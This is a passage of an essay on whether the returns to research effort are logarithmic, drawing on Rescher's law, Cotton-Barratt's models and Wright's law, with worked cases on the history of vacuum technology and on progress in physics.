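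*Estimating Idea Production* describes two meta-analyses. One found only weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas, and the other found fairly strongly diminishing returns to adding researchers at the same time. Economists call the second effect "stepping on toes" because people duplicate each other's work. If doubling the staff raises a year's results by only half, a hundred people working for one year achieve less than 40 percent of what ten people achieve in ten years. Cumulative effort is 100 person-years in both cases, so it doesn't capture this difference.

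### Rescher's law

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed logarithmic returns as a general law of science in *Scientific Progress* (1978). Rescher inferred this because first-rate discoveries seemed to arrive at a constant rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially. If both are true, the total number of first-rate discoveries grows as the logarithm of the effort.

Suppose effort doubles every decade and produces ten first-rate discoveries per decade. Each discovery then takes twice as much effort as one ten years earlier, and about a thousand times as much as one a century earlier. If annual effort stops growing, the next ten discoveries take about 14 years, the ten after that 29, and the ten after that 58. Steady progress therefore depends on exponential growth in effort, which cannot last indefinitely.

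The logarithmic law applies only to the best work. Rescher (2006), in *Epistemetrics*, distinguishes knowledge from information and considers counting items pointless, because one general truth can contain innumerable particular ones. Routine results may well grow in proportion to effort while important ones grow logarithmically. Historical data give the law some support, though Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, found that a square-root law fits the early phases of a discipline better.

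A count of first-rate discoveries can grow linearly just because of how the list is made. A historian compiling a chronology has a limited number of pages, and the Nobel committees award one physics prize a year however good the candidates are. Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, avoided such lists and used the literature as a whole. According to Physics World, they analysed 213 million papers published between 1800 and 2020, along with 7.6 million patents, and found that knowledge grew linearly while publications grew exponentially. Clancy notes that papers per author barely changed during the twentieth century, so the rise in papers largely reflects a rise in authors. This is better evidence for Rescher's claim than any list of great discoveries, but it depends on accepting a measure of knowledge computed from publications.

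New medicines follow the same pattern. Research effort by US drug companies rose about ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend. Steady yearly approvals make the total number of drugs grow linearly, as the law predicts. But the fit is loose, because approvals per unit of effort fell to one eleventh of their 1970 level by 2007 and then recovered to about one fifth, according to the online appendix.

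### Life expectancy

Lifespan was one of Manfred's four examples of super-logarithmic capability, but the data mostly contradict this. In *Pushing the Complexity Barrier* (2012), Gros examined a linear rise in human life expectancy over 170 years and argued that measurable results grow far more slowly than the resources used to produce them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) puts global life expectancy at 72.8 years in 2019, after rising by about a third of a year annually for several decades. Medical research grew exponentially over much of this period while life expectancy rose linearly, so the returns look logarithmic.

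Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, shows how to estimate returns to effort. If medical research grows by 3 percent a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3 percent increase in research adds 0.6 months. At that rate, research effort doubles in a little over 23 years, so a doubling adds about 14 months.

The rise in life expectancy is less linear within a single country. Guzey and colleagues calculate that US life expectancy rose by 0.38 years annually from 1900 to 1949, but by only 0.18 from 1950 to 2010. The gains slowed as medical research expanded. Clean water, better food and the survival of infants account for much of the earlier gain, so dividing all of it by research effort overstates how productive the research was.

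Manfred is partly right if we measure the risk of death instead of years of life. An adult's yearly risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age, so halving that risk for everyone would give a 68-year-old the former risk of a 60-year-old and add about eight years to adult life. Equal gains in life expectancy therefore require equal percentage cuts in the risk of death, much as equal gains in Elo multiply the odds of winning by the same factor. If years of life grow with the logarithm of medical effort, the risk of death falls as a power of that effort. But someone deciding how long to save for retirement needs to know the number of years, and measured in years, lifespan is not a counterexample to rwallace.

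### Problems of unequal difficulty

Rescher explained the law by the limits of scientific instruments, so his explanation applies only to fields that depend on them. Cotton-Barratt independently derived the same law from a more general model. In his model, a field contains many separate problems whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude. There are about as many problems between difficulty 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones. Researchers solve the easiest problems first.

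| Difficulty of each problem | Number of problems | Total effort so far | Problems solved so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 110 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,110 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 11,110 | 40 |

Each new group takes about ten times as much effort as all the previous ones together and yields ten more solutions, so the number solved grows as the logarithm of effort. Similarly, if a single problem's difficulty is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude, each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the chance of solving it.

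Researchers do not know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite extreme, where they divide their effort equally among all unsolved problems. With 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before, they solve 16 after 200 units of effort, 58 after 1,000 and 81 after 2,000. If returns were logarithmic, an extra unit of effort would be worth half as much at 2,000 units as at 1,000. Here its value falls only by a factor of 1.4, because effort becomes concentrated on the few problems left. Cotton-Barratt doubted that this happens much in practice, since work on a field usually raises new questions faster than it closes old ones. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9, close to the logarithmic value of 2.

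This derivation depends almost entirely on the assumption that problems are spread evenly across levels of difficulty. If each level held twice as many problems as the last, researchers would solve totals of 10, 30, 70 and 150 problems with 10, 210, 4,210 and 84,210 units of effort. In the long run, every twentyfold increase in effort would double the number solved, which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.23. If each level held half as many problems as the last, no amount of effort would solve more than 20. *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related criticism that a model in which lines of inquiry vary in promise by many orders of magnitude largely assumes its conclusion.

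The model is a reasonable starting point when little is known about a field. Cotton-Barratt expected it to fail at the beginning of a field, when returns may be higher, and near the end, when they may be lower.

### The best of many attempts

A second derivation treats research as trial and error. Each attempt produces a design of random quality, and only the best design so far is useful. The economist Samuel Kortum built a model of economic growth on this idea in 1997, and Jones (2022) generalised it in *Recipes and Economic Growth*.

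After *K* attempts, the chance that the next one beats the record is about 1/*K*, whatever the distribution of quality. In an unchanging climate, for example, the thousandth day of observations has a one in a thousand chance of being the hottest yet. Adding up these chances gives about 7.5 records in the first thousand attempts and 14.4 in the first million. The number of breakthroughs, in the sense of new records, therefore grows logarithmically with the number of attempts.

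How much each record improves on the last depends on how common exceptionally good designs are, which is described by the upper tail of the distribution. In an exponential tail, the chance that an attempt exceeds quality *x* is *e*^(−*x*), which shrinks by the same factor with every unit of quality. A typical record after *K* attempts is the level that an attempt exceeds with probability 1/*K*, and setting *e*^(−*x*) equal to 1/*K* gives *x* = ln *K*. In a Pareto tail, which is much fatter, the chance is *x*^(−*a*), and the same step gives *x* = *K*^(1/*a*). The table uses *a* = 2.

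| Attempts | Typical best, exponential tail | Typical best, Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 32 |
| 2,000 | 7.6 | 45 |
| 4,000 | 8.3 | 63 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1,000 |

Each doubling of attempts adds 0.7 to the best design in the first case and multiplies it by 1.41 in the second. Some tails between these two make the best design grow as the square or cube of the logarithm, the same forms that the better factoring methods produced. Tails thinner than the exponential, such as the normal distribution's, make it grow more slowly than the logarithm.

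Kortum needed a Pareto tail to explain steady exponential growth in an economy whose research force grows exponentially. Jones was uncomfortable assuming something so specific and offered an alternative, in which new ideas are combinations of existing ingredients. *N* ingredients can form 2^*N* recipes. Even with an exponential tail, the best recipe improves in proportion to the logarithm of the number of recipes, and therefore in proportion to *N*.

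Those returns are logarithmic if effort is measured by the number of recipes tested, and linear if it is measured by the number of ingredients. Counting ingredients is useful only if researchers can judge the new combinations without trying each one, and every added ingredient doubles the number they have to judge. When Paul Romer presented similar calculations, the economist George Akerlof is said to have objected that most combinations would be bad ones, like chicken ice cream.

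Jones tested the two models against the flow of new ideas. Kortum's model predicts that a growing research force produces a constant number of valuable ideas each year, each a large percentage improvement, while the combinatorial model predicts a growing number of small improvements. Patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which favours the combinatorial model, though these counts could also rise because patent offices and journals lower their standards over time.

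### Wright's law

The manufacturing rule that prompted Perplexed's question to rwallace is called Wright's law, after the engineer Theodore Wright, who described it for aircraft in 1936. The percentage saved on the cost of each unit when cumulative output doubles varies by product. When the saving is 20 percent, the goods obtained per dollar rise as cumulative output to the power 0.32.

Cotton-Barratt derives Wright's law from logarithmic returns. Workers and engineers learn by producing, so the effort that goes into learning grows in proportion to output, and each doubling of that effort yields the same number of improvements. The improvements compound, because a change that saves 7 percent saves 7 percent of whatever cost is left. Three such changes per doubling cut the cost by about 20 percent. The number of improvements therefore grows as the logarithm of effort while the cost follows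 a power law, so Rescher's law and Wright's law can both hold in the same factory. Cotton-Barratt suggests that Moore's law arose in the same way, as chip production grew exponentially.

The exponent is higher if effort is measured in money instead of units, because later units cost less and doubling the total spent more than doubles the number made. At a 20 percent learning rate, goods per dollar rise as cumulative spending to the power 0.47, so each doubling of spending multiplies goods per dollar by about 1.39. Falling costs may also cause some of the growth in output, since a product that becomes cheaper for another reason sells more, and its cumulative output then doubles sooner. A company that doubles production expecting the historical 20 percent saving may therefore save less.

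## Worked case: the making of vacuum

Vacuum is the only one of the four examples in Manfred's comment on *The Curve of Capability* that Manfred called a foom. The claim that each small improvement made it far more useful is easier to check than most, because vacuum has an agreed measure and physicists have recorded it since about 1660. In practice, a vacuum is any space that holds less gas than the air around it, and the lower the pressure of the remaining gas, the better the vacuum. The traditional unit is the Torr, which is 1/760 of normal atmospheric pressure.

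### The record since 1660

Otto von Guericke, the mayor of Magdeburg, began building air pumps in the 1640s. In his most famous demonstration, teams of horses failed to separate two hemispheres after he had pumped out the air between them. Nobody knows how good his vacuum was, because he had no gauge. Robert Boyle took the first pressure reading around 1660, with a column of mercury inside the evacuated vessel.

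The table's figures up to 1918 come from Redhead's *History of Vacuum Devices*, and those for 1950 and 1963 come from *Ultrahigh Vacuum* (1963) by Daniel Alpert, who co-invented the gauge in the 1950 row. The last two rows come from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Chiggiato (2019) reports the room-temperature record, and *BASE-STEP* (2023) gives the figure for the cold trap.

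| Date | Who | Lowest pressure (Torr) | Pump | Gauge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1640s–50s | Guericke | unknown | piston | none |
| about 1660 | Boyle and Hooke | 6 | piston | mercury column |
| 1704 | Hauksbee | 1.9 | twin pistons | mercury column |
| 1851 | Newman | 0.5 | piston | mercury column |
| 1855 | Geissler | 0.1 | mercury piston in glass | mercury column |
| by 1884 | Crookes and Gimingham | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Sprengel pump | McLeod gauge |
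| 1894 | Kahlbaum | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Sprengel pump | McLeod gauge |
| 1913–15 | Gaede | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | molecular-drag pump | Dushman's test |
| 1918 | Sherwood | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | mercury diffusion pump | triode ionization gauge |
| 1950 | Bayard and Alpert | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | diffusion pump | Bayard-Alpert gauge |
| by 1963 | Lafferty | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | ion pump and liquid nitrogen | magnetron gauge |
| from the 1970s | CERN, room temperature | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | collider technology | direct reading |
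| 2014–16 | CERN, cold trap | below 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | walls near absolute zero | survival of antiprotons |

The pumps work on different principles. In Hermann Sprengel's pump of 1865, drops of mercury fell down a narrow glass tube, trapping a little gas between them and carrying it away. Wolfgang Gaede's molecular-drag pump had a rotor that spun so fast that molecules hitting it picked up its motion and drifted towards the exhaust. The diffusion pump, which Gaede and Irving Langmuir invented independently in 1915–16, drove molecules towards the exhaust with a jet of mercury vapour and had no moving parts.

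The pace was very uneven. Between Boyle and 1851 the pressure fell by a factor of 12 in 190 years. Between Geissler and Kahlbaum it fell by a factor of 33,000 in 39 years, and by 1918 it had fallen by another factor of 150. The record then stood for more than thirty years before falling by a factor of 50,000 in little more than a decade. The percentage rate of improvement rose sharply in the 1850s and again in 1950, but the faster rate did not last either time.

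### What each improvement was good for

Guericke's hemispheres held together because the air outside pressed on them and almost nothing inside pressed back. At 6 Torr, the pressure Boyle reached, the remaining gas cancels less than 1 percent of that force, so even a perfect vacuum would have held them together only slightly more strongly. Redhead says pumps improved so little in two centuries because most vacuum experiments were mechanical and did not need lower pressures.

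That changed in 1854, when the physicist Julius Plücker wanted to study electric discharges in thin gas and asked his glassblower, Heinrich Geissler, for a better pump. Discharges, and later electron beams, depend mainly on the mean free path, the average distance a molecule travels before it hits another. *Vacuum systems* (Baglin and Kersevan, 2024) gives it as *kT*/(√2 π*Pσ*²), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the temperature, *P* the pressure and *σ* the diameter of a molecule, about 0.3 nanometres. Halving the pressure therefore doubles the mean free path, which is about 70 nanometres in ordinary air and 0.05 millimetres at 1 Torr.

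An electron travels about 5.7 times as far between collisions as a molecule does, because it is much smaller and faster. If its mean free path is *λ*, its chance of crossing a tube of length *L* without a collision is *e*^(−*L*/*λ*). The table applies this to a tube 10 centimetres long, treating the molecules as hard balls. Its last column shows how long a clean surface stays clean. At 10⁻⁶ Torr, enough molecules strike a surface each second to cover it with a layer one molecule thick, if they all stick.

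| Pressure (Torr) | Mean free path in air | Electrons that cross 10 cm untouched | Time to cover a clean surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 mm | none | a millionth of a second |
| 10⁻² | 5 mm | 3% | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 10⁻³ | 5 cm | 71% | 1 millisecond |
| 10⁻⁴ | 50 cm | 97% | 10 milliseconds |
| 10⁻⁶ | 50 m | 99.97% | 1 second |
| 10⁻⁸ | 5 km | practically all | under 2 minutes |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 500 km | practically all | nearly 3 hours |
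| 10⁻¹² | 50,000 km | practically all | 12 days |

Manfred is plainly right about one part of the table. Halving the pressure from 0.01 to 0.005 Torr raises the share of electrons that get through from 3 to 19 percent, so a slightly better vacuum makes a much better tube. Once the pressure is down to 10⁻⁴ Torr, the next thousandfold improvement can add at most three percentage points. A longer tube moves the steep part of the curve to a lower pressure but does not change its shape.

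The history of lamps and valves roughly follows this pattern. Light bulbs were the product that first paid for industrial vacuum pumps. By the end of the 1870s Thomas Edison was making bulbs evacuated to about 10⁻³ Torr, although William Crookes's laboratory methods could reach far lower pressures. A bulb needs a vacuum mainly to stop the filament from burning. In 1913 Langmuir showed that a tungsten filament lasts longer in an inert gas, which slows its evaporation, so filling the bulb with gas worked better than improving its vacuum. The ordinary bulb that Baglin and Kersevan describe contains argon at 0.7 atmospheres.

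The value of a better vacuum can depend on an invention elsewhere, as it did with X-ray tubes. Early tubes, like the one with which Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, needed a trace of gas to supply charged particles, so they stopped working if the vacuum was too good. William Coolidge's tube of 1913 drew its electrons from a hot filament instead and could use the best vacuum available. Radio valves also moved to better vacuums. Lafferty (1981), in *Vacuum*, writes that 10⁻⁷ Torr met the needs of the valve industry from about 1920. He adds that "getters", chemicals inside the sealed tube that soak up stray gas, did more for the vacuum in these early products than the pumps did.

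By then a valve gained nothing from a tenfold better vacuum, but a physicist studying metal surfaces gained a great deal. At 10⁻⁷ Torr a layer of gas covers a clean surface in about ten seconds. At 10⁻¹⁰ Torr the surface stays clean for nearly three hours, long enough for an experiment. Makers of thin films, including the metal layers on computer chips, also benefit. When a film grows by one atomic layer a second, about as many gas molecules as film atoms reach the surface at 10⁻⁶ Torr, but only about one gas molecule per thousand film atoms does at 10⁻⁹ Torr. Each tenfold improvement in the vacuum removes nine tenths of the remaining contamination, which is valuable until the film is pure enough for its purpose.

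Particle accelerators needed little from vacuum technology until 1956, when Gerard O'Neill proposed the storage ring, in which particles circulate for a long time before they collide. *The development of ultrahigh and extreme high vacuum technology for physics research* (Dylla, 2003) recounts that O'Neill expected the beam to survive for a few seconds at 10⁻⁷ Torr. Two years later, he and a colleague calculated that vacuum methods from nuclear fusion research would extend this to hours. Above a sharp threshold of about 10⁻⁹ Torr, the beam in CERN's first proton collider, the Intersecting Storage Rings (ISR), could drive ionized gas into the walls, releasing more gas in an avalanche that destroyed the beam.

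The vacuum in storage rings has since reached a plateau too. According to Baglin and Kersevan, the beam in the Large Hadron Collider would survive collisions with stray gas for 4.5 years, about 400 times the design lifetime, so a better vacuum would be of little use to the experiments.

Usefulness therefore rose in steps, climbing steeply and then levelling off, and where each step fell depended on the length of a tube or the duration of an experiment. Alpert's view was closer to Manfred's. He wrote that in every application "if high vacuum is good, ultrahigh vacuum is far better", and said the inventors had not foreseen most of the uses, which is good evidence that people underestimated the next step. But Alpert had helped to invent the technology, and Lafferty, who held the pressure record at the time, judged that by 1960 systems below 10⁻⁹ Torr were good enough for practically all industrial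 purposes and most scientific ones.

### Thirty years at 10⁻⁸ Torr

The long halt after 1918 was mostly a fault in the gauge. A triode ionization gauge has a hot filament, a wire grid around it and a metal cylinder around both. The grid, at about 150 volts, attracts electrons from the filament. Some of these electrons hit gas molecules on the way and knock out other electrons, leaving positive ions that drift to the cylinder, which is at the lowest voltage. The ions produce a current proportional to the number of gas molecules, and so to the pressure.

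However carefully experimenters baked and cleaned their equipment, this current never fell below the value for about 10⁻⁸ Torr. Most of them blamed the pumps. Manufacturers published graphs in which the speed of a diffusion pump dropped to zero at 10⁻⁸ Torr, and according to Redhead they were still doing so in the 1960s. But there were signs that something else was wrong. *Gauges for ultrahigh vacuum* (Lange, 1972) mentions researchers who saw a surface keep changing while the gauge reading stayed the same.

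Wayne Nottingham, a physicist at MIT, suggested the explanation. When the electrons strike the grid, they produce weak X-rays that knock other electrons out of the cylinder. An electron leaving the cylinder gives the same reading as a positive ion arriving, so the gauge shows a current even when there is no gas. Robert Bayard and Alpert tested the idea by moving the filament outside the grid and replacing the large cylinder with a fine wire down the middle. The wire still collected the ions but caught less than a hundredth of the X-rays, and the gauge could read down to about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ Torr.

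The missing knowledge had existed for more than a decade. Redhead writes that engineers working on high-power valves understood very well by the late 1930s that X-rays could release electrons in this way, but that they and the vacuum specialists apparently never discussed it. He is also sure that some experimenters, including Nottingham, had reached pressures far below 10⁻⁸ Torr before 1950 but could not prove it. The drop in 1950 therefore includes improvements from the previous decades, much as the jump in Go programs included years of unused hardware progress.

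The older readings may instead be too low. The McLeod gauge of 1874 uses mercury to compress a large volume of thin gas into a small one, which raises its pressure enough to read. The user then calculates the original pressure with Boyle's law. Water vapour condenses when compressed and drops out of the reading, so the true pressures in Crookes's and Kahlbaum's apparatus may have been higher than they reported. If the late nineteenth-century figures are too low and those of the 1930s and 1940s too high, real progress was steadier than the table suggests, and the instruments account for part of both the halt and the burst that followed.

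Gauge readings remained doubtful even after 1950. Lange reports that at a true oxygen pressure of 10⁻⁹ Torr, a normal Bayard-Alpert gauge could read five times too high because its electrons also knocked ions off gas stuck to the grid. At lower electron currents, the reading could be a hundred times too high. When Alpert listed the lowest pressures of 1963, he noted that the person who took each of the most extreme readings had also designed the gauge.

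### Whether better vacuum led to better vacuum

Some tools of vacuum technology were products of earlier vacuums, most clearly the triode gauge. Lange describes the early gauges as resembling simple radio valves and credits the valve industry with fostering them. Good pumps made good valves possible, and a valve deliberately opened to gas could serve as a gauge for testing pumps.

Another loop began with a defect in a gauge. Frans Penning's gauge of 1937 used an electric discharge in a magnetic field, which removed the gas it was supposed to measure. In 1958 Lewis Hall of Varian used the same effect to make the sputter-ion pump, which buries gas in its own metal walls. Work on accelerators also improved vacuum technology. The engineers who built the ISR learned to bake sheet steel in a vacuum at 900°C for two hours, which removed nine tenths of its hydrogen. Chiggiato notes that laboratories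 still use pumps and gauges developed for the ISR.

So there was feedback, but it was slow and depended on people noticing what others in neighbouring fields had made. It took 21 years for anyone to turn Penning's gauge into a pump. The valve engineers' knowledge of X-rays took more than ten years to reach people whose gauges were a kind of valve. The industry that had paid for much of the early progress was content with 10⁻⁷ Torr. A better vacuum also did not help anyone design pumps more quickly, whereas a faster computer can speed up the design of chips.

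The strongest link was in research on surfaces. Alpert explained that below about 10⁻¹¹ Torr, a gauge reading depends as much on gas sticking to the gauge's electrodes as on the gas in the chamber. He added that physicists could study this effect only in the best vacuums they could make, so each improvement helped them identify the obstacles to the next. If this feedback had been strong, progress should have accelerated in the 1960s, when hundreds of laboratories had the new equipment. In 1981, Lafferty found that surface research since 1965 had refined existing equipment but had led to no basically new concepts for it.

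### The plateau after the 1960s

In 1999 CERN published *Extreme High Vacuum*, another survey by Redhead, a historian of vacuum devices who had designed several gauges himself. He found that the lowest pressures had stayed roughly constant for 35 years. CERN's room-temperature record, which the CERN Courier describes as a direct laboratory measurement, is consistent with that finding. It was about 27 times lower than Lafferty's, a small change beside the 50,000-fold drop of the years before. Chiggiato reported in 2019 that the record still stood.

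Hydrogen causes most of the difficulty. Steel contains dissolved hydrogen, which seeps out for years. In an abstract for a meeting of the AVS, a vacuum science society, Makfir Sefa and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology said that this hydrogen limits how low the pressure in a vacuum system can go. Hydrogen is also harder to freeze out than other gases. Lafferty gives the vapour pressure of solid hydrogen at 4.2 kelvin, the boiling point of helium, as about 10⁻⁷ Torr, compared with less than 10⁻¹⁰ Torr for the other gases he considers. Engineers can bake the hydrogen out of the steel beforehand, but Physics World's *Shedding light on XHV capable materials* reports that the industry still does not agree on the best combination of metal, shape and treatment.

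A much better vacuum is possible in a small sealed can cooled to a few degrees above absolute zero. BASE, an experiment at CERN that compares protons with antiprotons, keeps its antiprotons in such a can. Antiprotons are annihilated when they meet gas molecules, so the longer they survive, the better the vacuum. *BASE-STEP* gives a survival time of about 5 seconds at 10⁻¹⁰ millibars (a millibar is 0.75 Torr) and about three months at 10⁻¹⁶. BASE kept antiprotons for up to 405 days, and its researchers inferred from this a pressure below 10⁻¹⁸ millibars. *Precision measurements of the fundamental properties of the proton and antiproton* (2020) reports that the researchers saw no antiprotons lost to residual gas between July 2014 and December 2016.

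This vacuum needs no special pump because the cold walls adsorb whatever gas is left, as *Ultra thin polymer foil cryogenic window for antiproton deceleration and storage* (2023) explains. This works for hydrogen too if there is very little of it. Dylla writes that the pressure over hydrogen on a surface near 4 kelvin stays below 10⁻¹¹ Torr only while the hydrogen forms less than a single layer, and a sealed can holds far too little gas to fill one. The method suits few other purposes because gas enters through any opening in the can, which is a problem for the team designing a portable version.

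Comparing pressures also exaggerates the trap's advantage over the room-temperature record. Pressure is the density of the gas multiplied by its temperature and Boltzmann's constant, so cold gas has a low pressure partly because its molecules move slowly. BASE's limit is 20,000 times lower than the room-temperature record in pressure, but only about 300 times lower in density, at 1.6 molecules per cubic centimetre instead of 480. Even specialists can overlook the effect of temperature. Baglin and Kersevan put the pressure in the trap ten times below BASE's limit and convert it to 2,400 molecules per cubic metre at 4.5 kelvin, but that is the density at room temperature. The density at 4.5 kelvin is about 160,000 molecules per cubic metre.

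Still, 1.6 molecules per cubic centimetre is remarkable. In 1981 Lafferty wrote that free space, with a few hydrogen atoms per cubic centimetre, was closer to a perfect vacuum than anything people had made. The trap is at least as empty as that. It has gone beyond the plateau for one purpose, but most users of vacuum have never needed one that good.

### The missing figures for effort

Testing rwallace's rule requires comparing these pressures with the cumulative effort that went into achieving them. Redhead and Alpert give dates, pressures and inventions, but not how many people worked on vacuum or how much the work cost. Lafferty reports that in 1949 only a few scientists in the world could get below 10⁻⁹ Torr, by tedious work on equipment they had built themselves, whereas by 1960 a laboratory could buy a system that did it in a few hours. This greater ease of use probably mattered more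 to most users than the record pressures did, but Lafferty's comparison doesn't measure the research needed to develop those systems.

The effort of pumping is a poor substitute. If the cylinder of a piston pump is as large as the vessel, each stroke halves the pressure, so seven strokes bring it from 760 Torr to about 6. Reaching Lafferty's 4 × 10⁻¹³ Torr takes only 44 more halvings, which a person with a perfect pump could do by hand in a morning. A real pump stops lowering the pressure much earlier, when gas leaks in or seeps out of the walls as fast as the pump removes it, so the work that matters is finding out where that gas comes from.

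Bigger pumps help only up to a point. The pressure a system settles at is the inflow of gas divided by the effective pumping speed, which depends partly on how easily gas can reach the pump. By Baglin and Kersevan's formulas, a pipe 10 metres long and 10 centimetres wide passes about 12 litres a second. A pump at one end rated at 60 litres a second therefore removes only 10 litres a second from the other end, and doubling the pump's speed raises this to only 10.9. Cleaner materials can reduce the pressure much more. Common pumps differ in speed by a factor of a few thousand, while the gas released by each square centimetre of material varies by a factor of about ten billion, from plastics to well-treated metals. Replacing rubber joints with ground glass and heating the apparatus, as Crookes did, could therefore lower the pressure further than any number of extra pumps.

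Even without data on effort, we can set a lower limit on the returns parameter. Suppose we measure capability as the inverse of pressure, so that halving the pressure doubles the capability. From Boyle to Lafferty, capability rose by a factor of 15 trillion. If Boyle and Robert Hooke had spent one person-year on their pump, proportional returns would have required 15 trillion person-years by 1963, more work than the human race has ever done. The returns parameter must therefore be above one. If the true total was a million person-years, which seems generous, effort doubled 20 times and capability 44 times, so the parameter is about 2.2.

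The same method gives a rough figure for the burst of progress after 1950. If cumulative effort grew tenfold by 1963, a 50,000-fold improvement implies a parameter of 4.7, close to the estimate for transistors. But if the best apparatus of the 1940s had already reached 10⁻¹⁰ Torr, a pressure too low for its gauge to measure, the improvement was only 250-fold and the parameter 2.4. About half of the apparent steepness would then have come from better measurement.

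All of this depends on the scale. If we instead count factors of ten in pressure, the same million person-years produced 13 of them, or about two thirds of one per doubling of effort, which fits a logarithmic law. The inverse of pressure is the better scale for someone who needs a clean surface, because the surface stays clean twice as long when the pressure halves. It is a bad scale for a maker of radio valves, because by 1920 vacuums were already as good as a valve could use.

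Manfred's claim about usefulness is roughly half right. In some periods, a little less gas made a device far better, and returns did later diminish, but plateaus separated these periods, one of them lasting two hundred years. If quality is measured as the inverse of pressure, returns to research were well above logarithmic. Whether usefulness rose faster than effort is still unknown. Finding out would require estimating what a clean surface is worth and counting the people who spent their careers looking for leaks.

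## Worked case: physical understanding

In the comments on *The Curve of Capability*, Manfred credited physics with "steady returns at least up to standard QM", because one thing leads to another and all of chemistry depends on quantum mechanics. Steady returns would mean that a year of a physicist's work brought as much new understanding in 1925 as in 1700. Manfred didn't need to claim that much, because returns can diminish and still be super-logarithmic. The claim also covers physics only up to standard quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and molecules that physicists worked out between 1925 and 1927.

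Manfred admitted that capability has several definitions here. The three most important measures are how many phenomena physics explains, how precisely it predicts them, and what people can do with it. These measures rose at different times.

### Phenomena explained

Isaac Newton's *Principia* (1687) derived the orbits of planets and comets, the tides and the flattened shape of the Earth from three laws of motion and one of gravity. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of 1865 united electricity, magnetism and light and implied the existence of radio waves, which Heinrich Hertz produced about twenty years later. Neither theory could explain why atoms exist. Maxwell's equations imply that an electron circling a nucleus would radiate away its energy and fall in within a billionth of a second.

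Erwin Schrödinger's equation of 1926 gave the correct energies of the hydrogen atom, and in 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used it to explain why two hydrogen atoms bind together. Two years later Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind all of chemistry were completely known, which is almost exactly Manfred's point. But Dirac added that the equations were much too complicated to solve. An exact description needs three coordinates for each electron. At ten values per coordinate, one electron takes 1,000 numbers and the ten electrons of a water molecule take 10³⁰. Each extra electron multiplies the work by a thousand, so the size of molecule a chemist can handle this way grows only as the logarithm of effort.

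Chemists needed approximations. The most successful, density functional theory, dates from 1964–65 and uses only the density of electrons in ordinary space, so the computation typically grows as the cube of the number of electrons. Quantum mechanics therefore took most of a century to explain chemistry in practice, though it had done so in principle within a few years.

The Standard Model, which physicists assembled between 1961 and 1973, covers all the known elementary particles and every force except gravity. It explained hundreds of short-lived particles as combinations of a few kinds of quark, but it changed almost nothing in chemistry.

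Whether this sequence shows steady returns depends on what we count. Chemists have registered more than 200 million substances. If each counts as a phenomenon, quantum mechanics explained more phenomena than all earlier physics put together, but if only general laws count, it added one to the few already known.

The figures for effort are rough too. *Science Abstracts*, a British journal that summarised new physics papers, covered 1,595 authors in 1909. If the field grew by 5 percent a year, its cumulative effort nearly quadrupled between 1900 and 1927, so physicists went from being baffled by atoms to having a working theory of them in about two doublings. Battiston and five co-authors (2019) traced the careers of 135,877 physicists through their publications. That is 85 times the 1909 figure, or about six doublings, although it covers whole careers rather than a single year. Nothing physicists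 have found since 1927 explains as much of the everyday world. But many of them were not looking for new laws. According to Discover, more than 62,000 physicists, over 40 percent of those with a speciality, work on condensed matter, which is largely quantum mechanics applied to solids and liquids.

Asking physicists to judge discoveries avoids the problem of units. Clancy's *Science is getting harder* describes a 2018 survey in which Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen showed scientists two Nobel-winning discoveries from their own field and asked which was more important. The 93 physicists, who UnHerd says came from the world's top departments, rated discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s highest and those from later decades lower. This decline is probably not just nostalgia. Older discoveries have an advantage because they fill the textbooks, but that is also true in chemistry and medicine,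 where *Science is getting harder* reports that discoveries from the second half of the century rated higher than those from the first.

### Precision

Precision improved much more smoothly than explanation. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, by about 575 arcseconds a century, and Newton's theory explained all but 43 of them. Albert Einstein's general relativity explained the rest in 1915.

The most precise predictions are of the electron's strength as a magnet. In suitable units, Dirac's 1928 equation gives exactly 1, while the measured value is about 1.00116. Quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and electrons, corrects Dirac's value using Feynman diagrams, each representing one way the electron can emit and reabsorb light. The table leaves out the small effects of heavier particles. Its dates are for exact or nearly exact results, and rougher numerical ones came earlier.

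| Completed | Diagrams calculated so far | Error remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 0 | 1 × 10⁻³ |
| 1948 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1957 | 8 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1996 | 80 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 2017 | 971 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |

From the first diagram to the 971st, the number of diagrams doubled ten times and the error halved 22 times, which gives a returns parameter of 2.2. If we count correct digits instead, the returns are logarithmic, because each tenfold increase in diagrams adds a little over two digits. Both figures overstate the returns on the later work, because they count every diagram as the same amount of effort. Julian Schwinger calculated the first diagram by hand, while the hardest later ones needed large computers.

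Few people can use twelve digits of precision. Chemists predicting reactions usually aim for an error of about 1 percent of a typical bond's strength. Precision beyond that mainly helps physicists test the theory itself.

### Practical use

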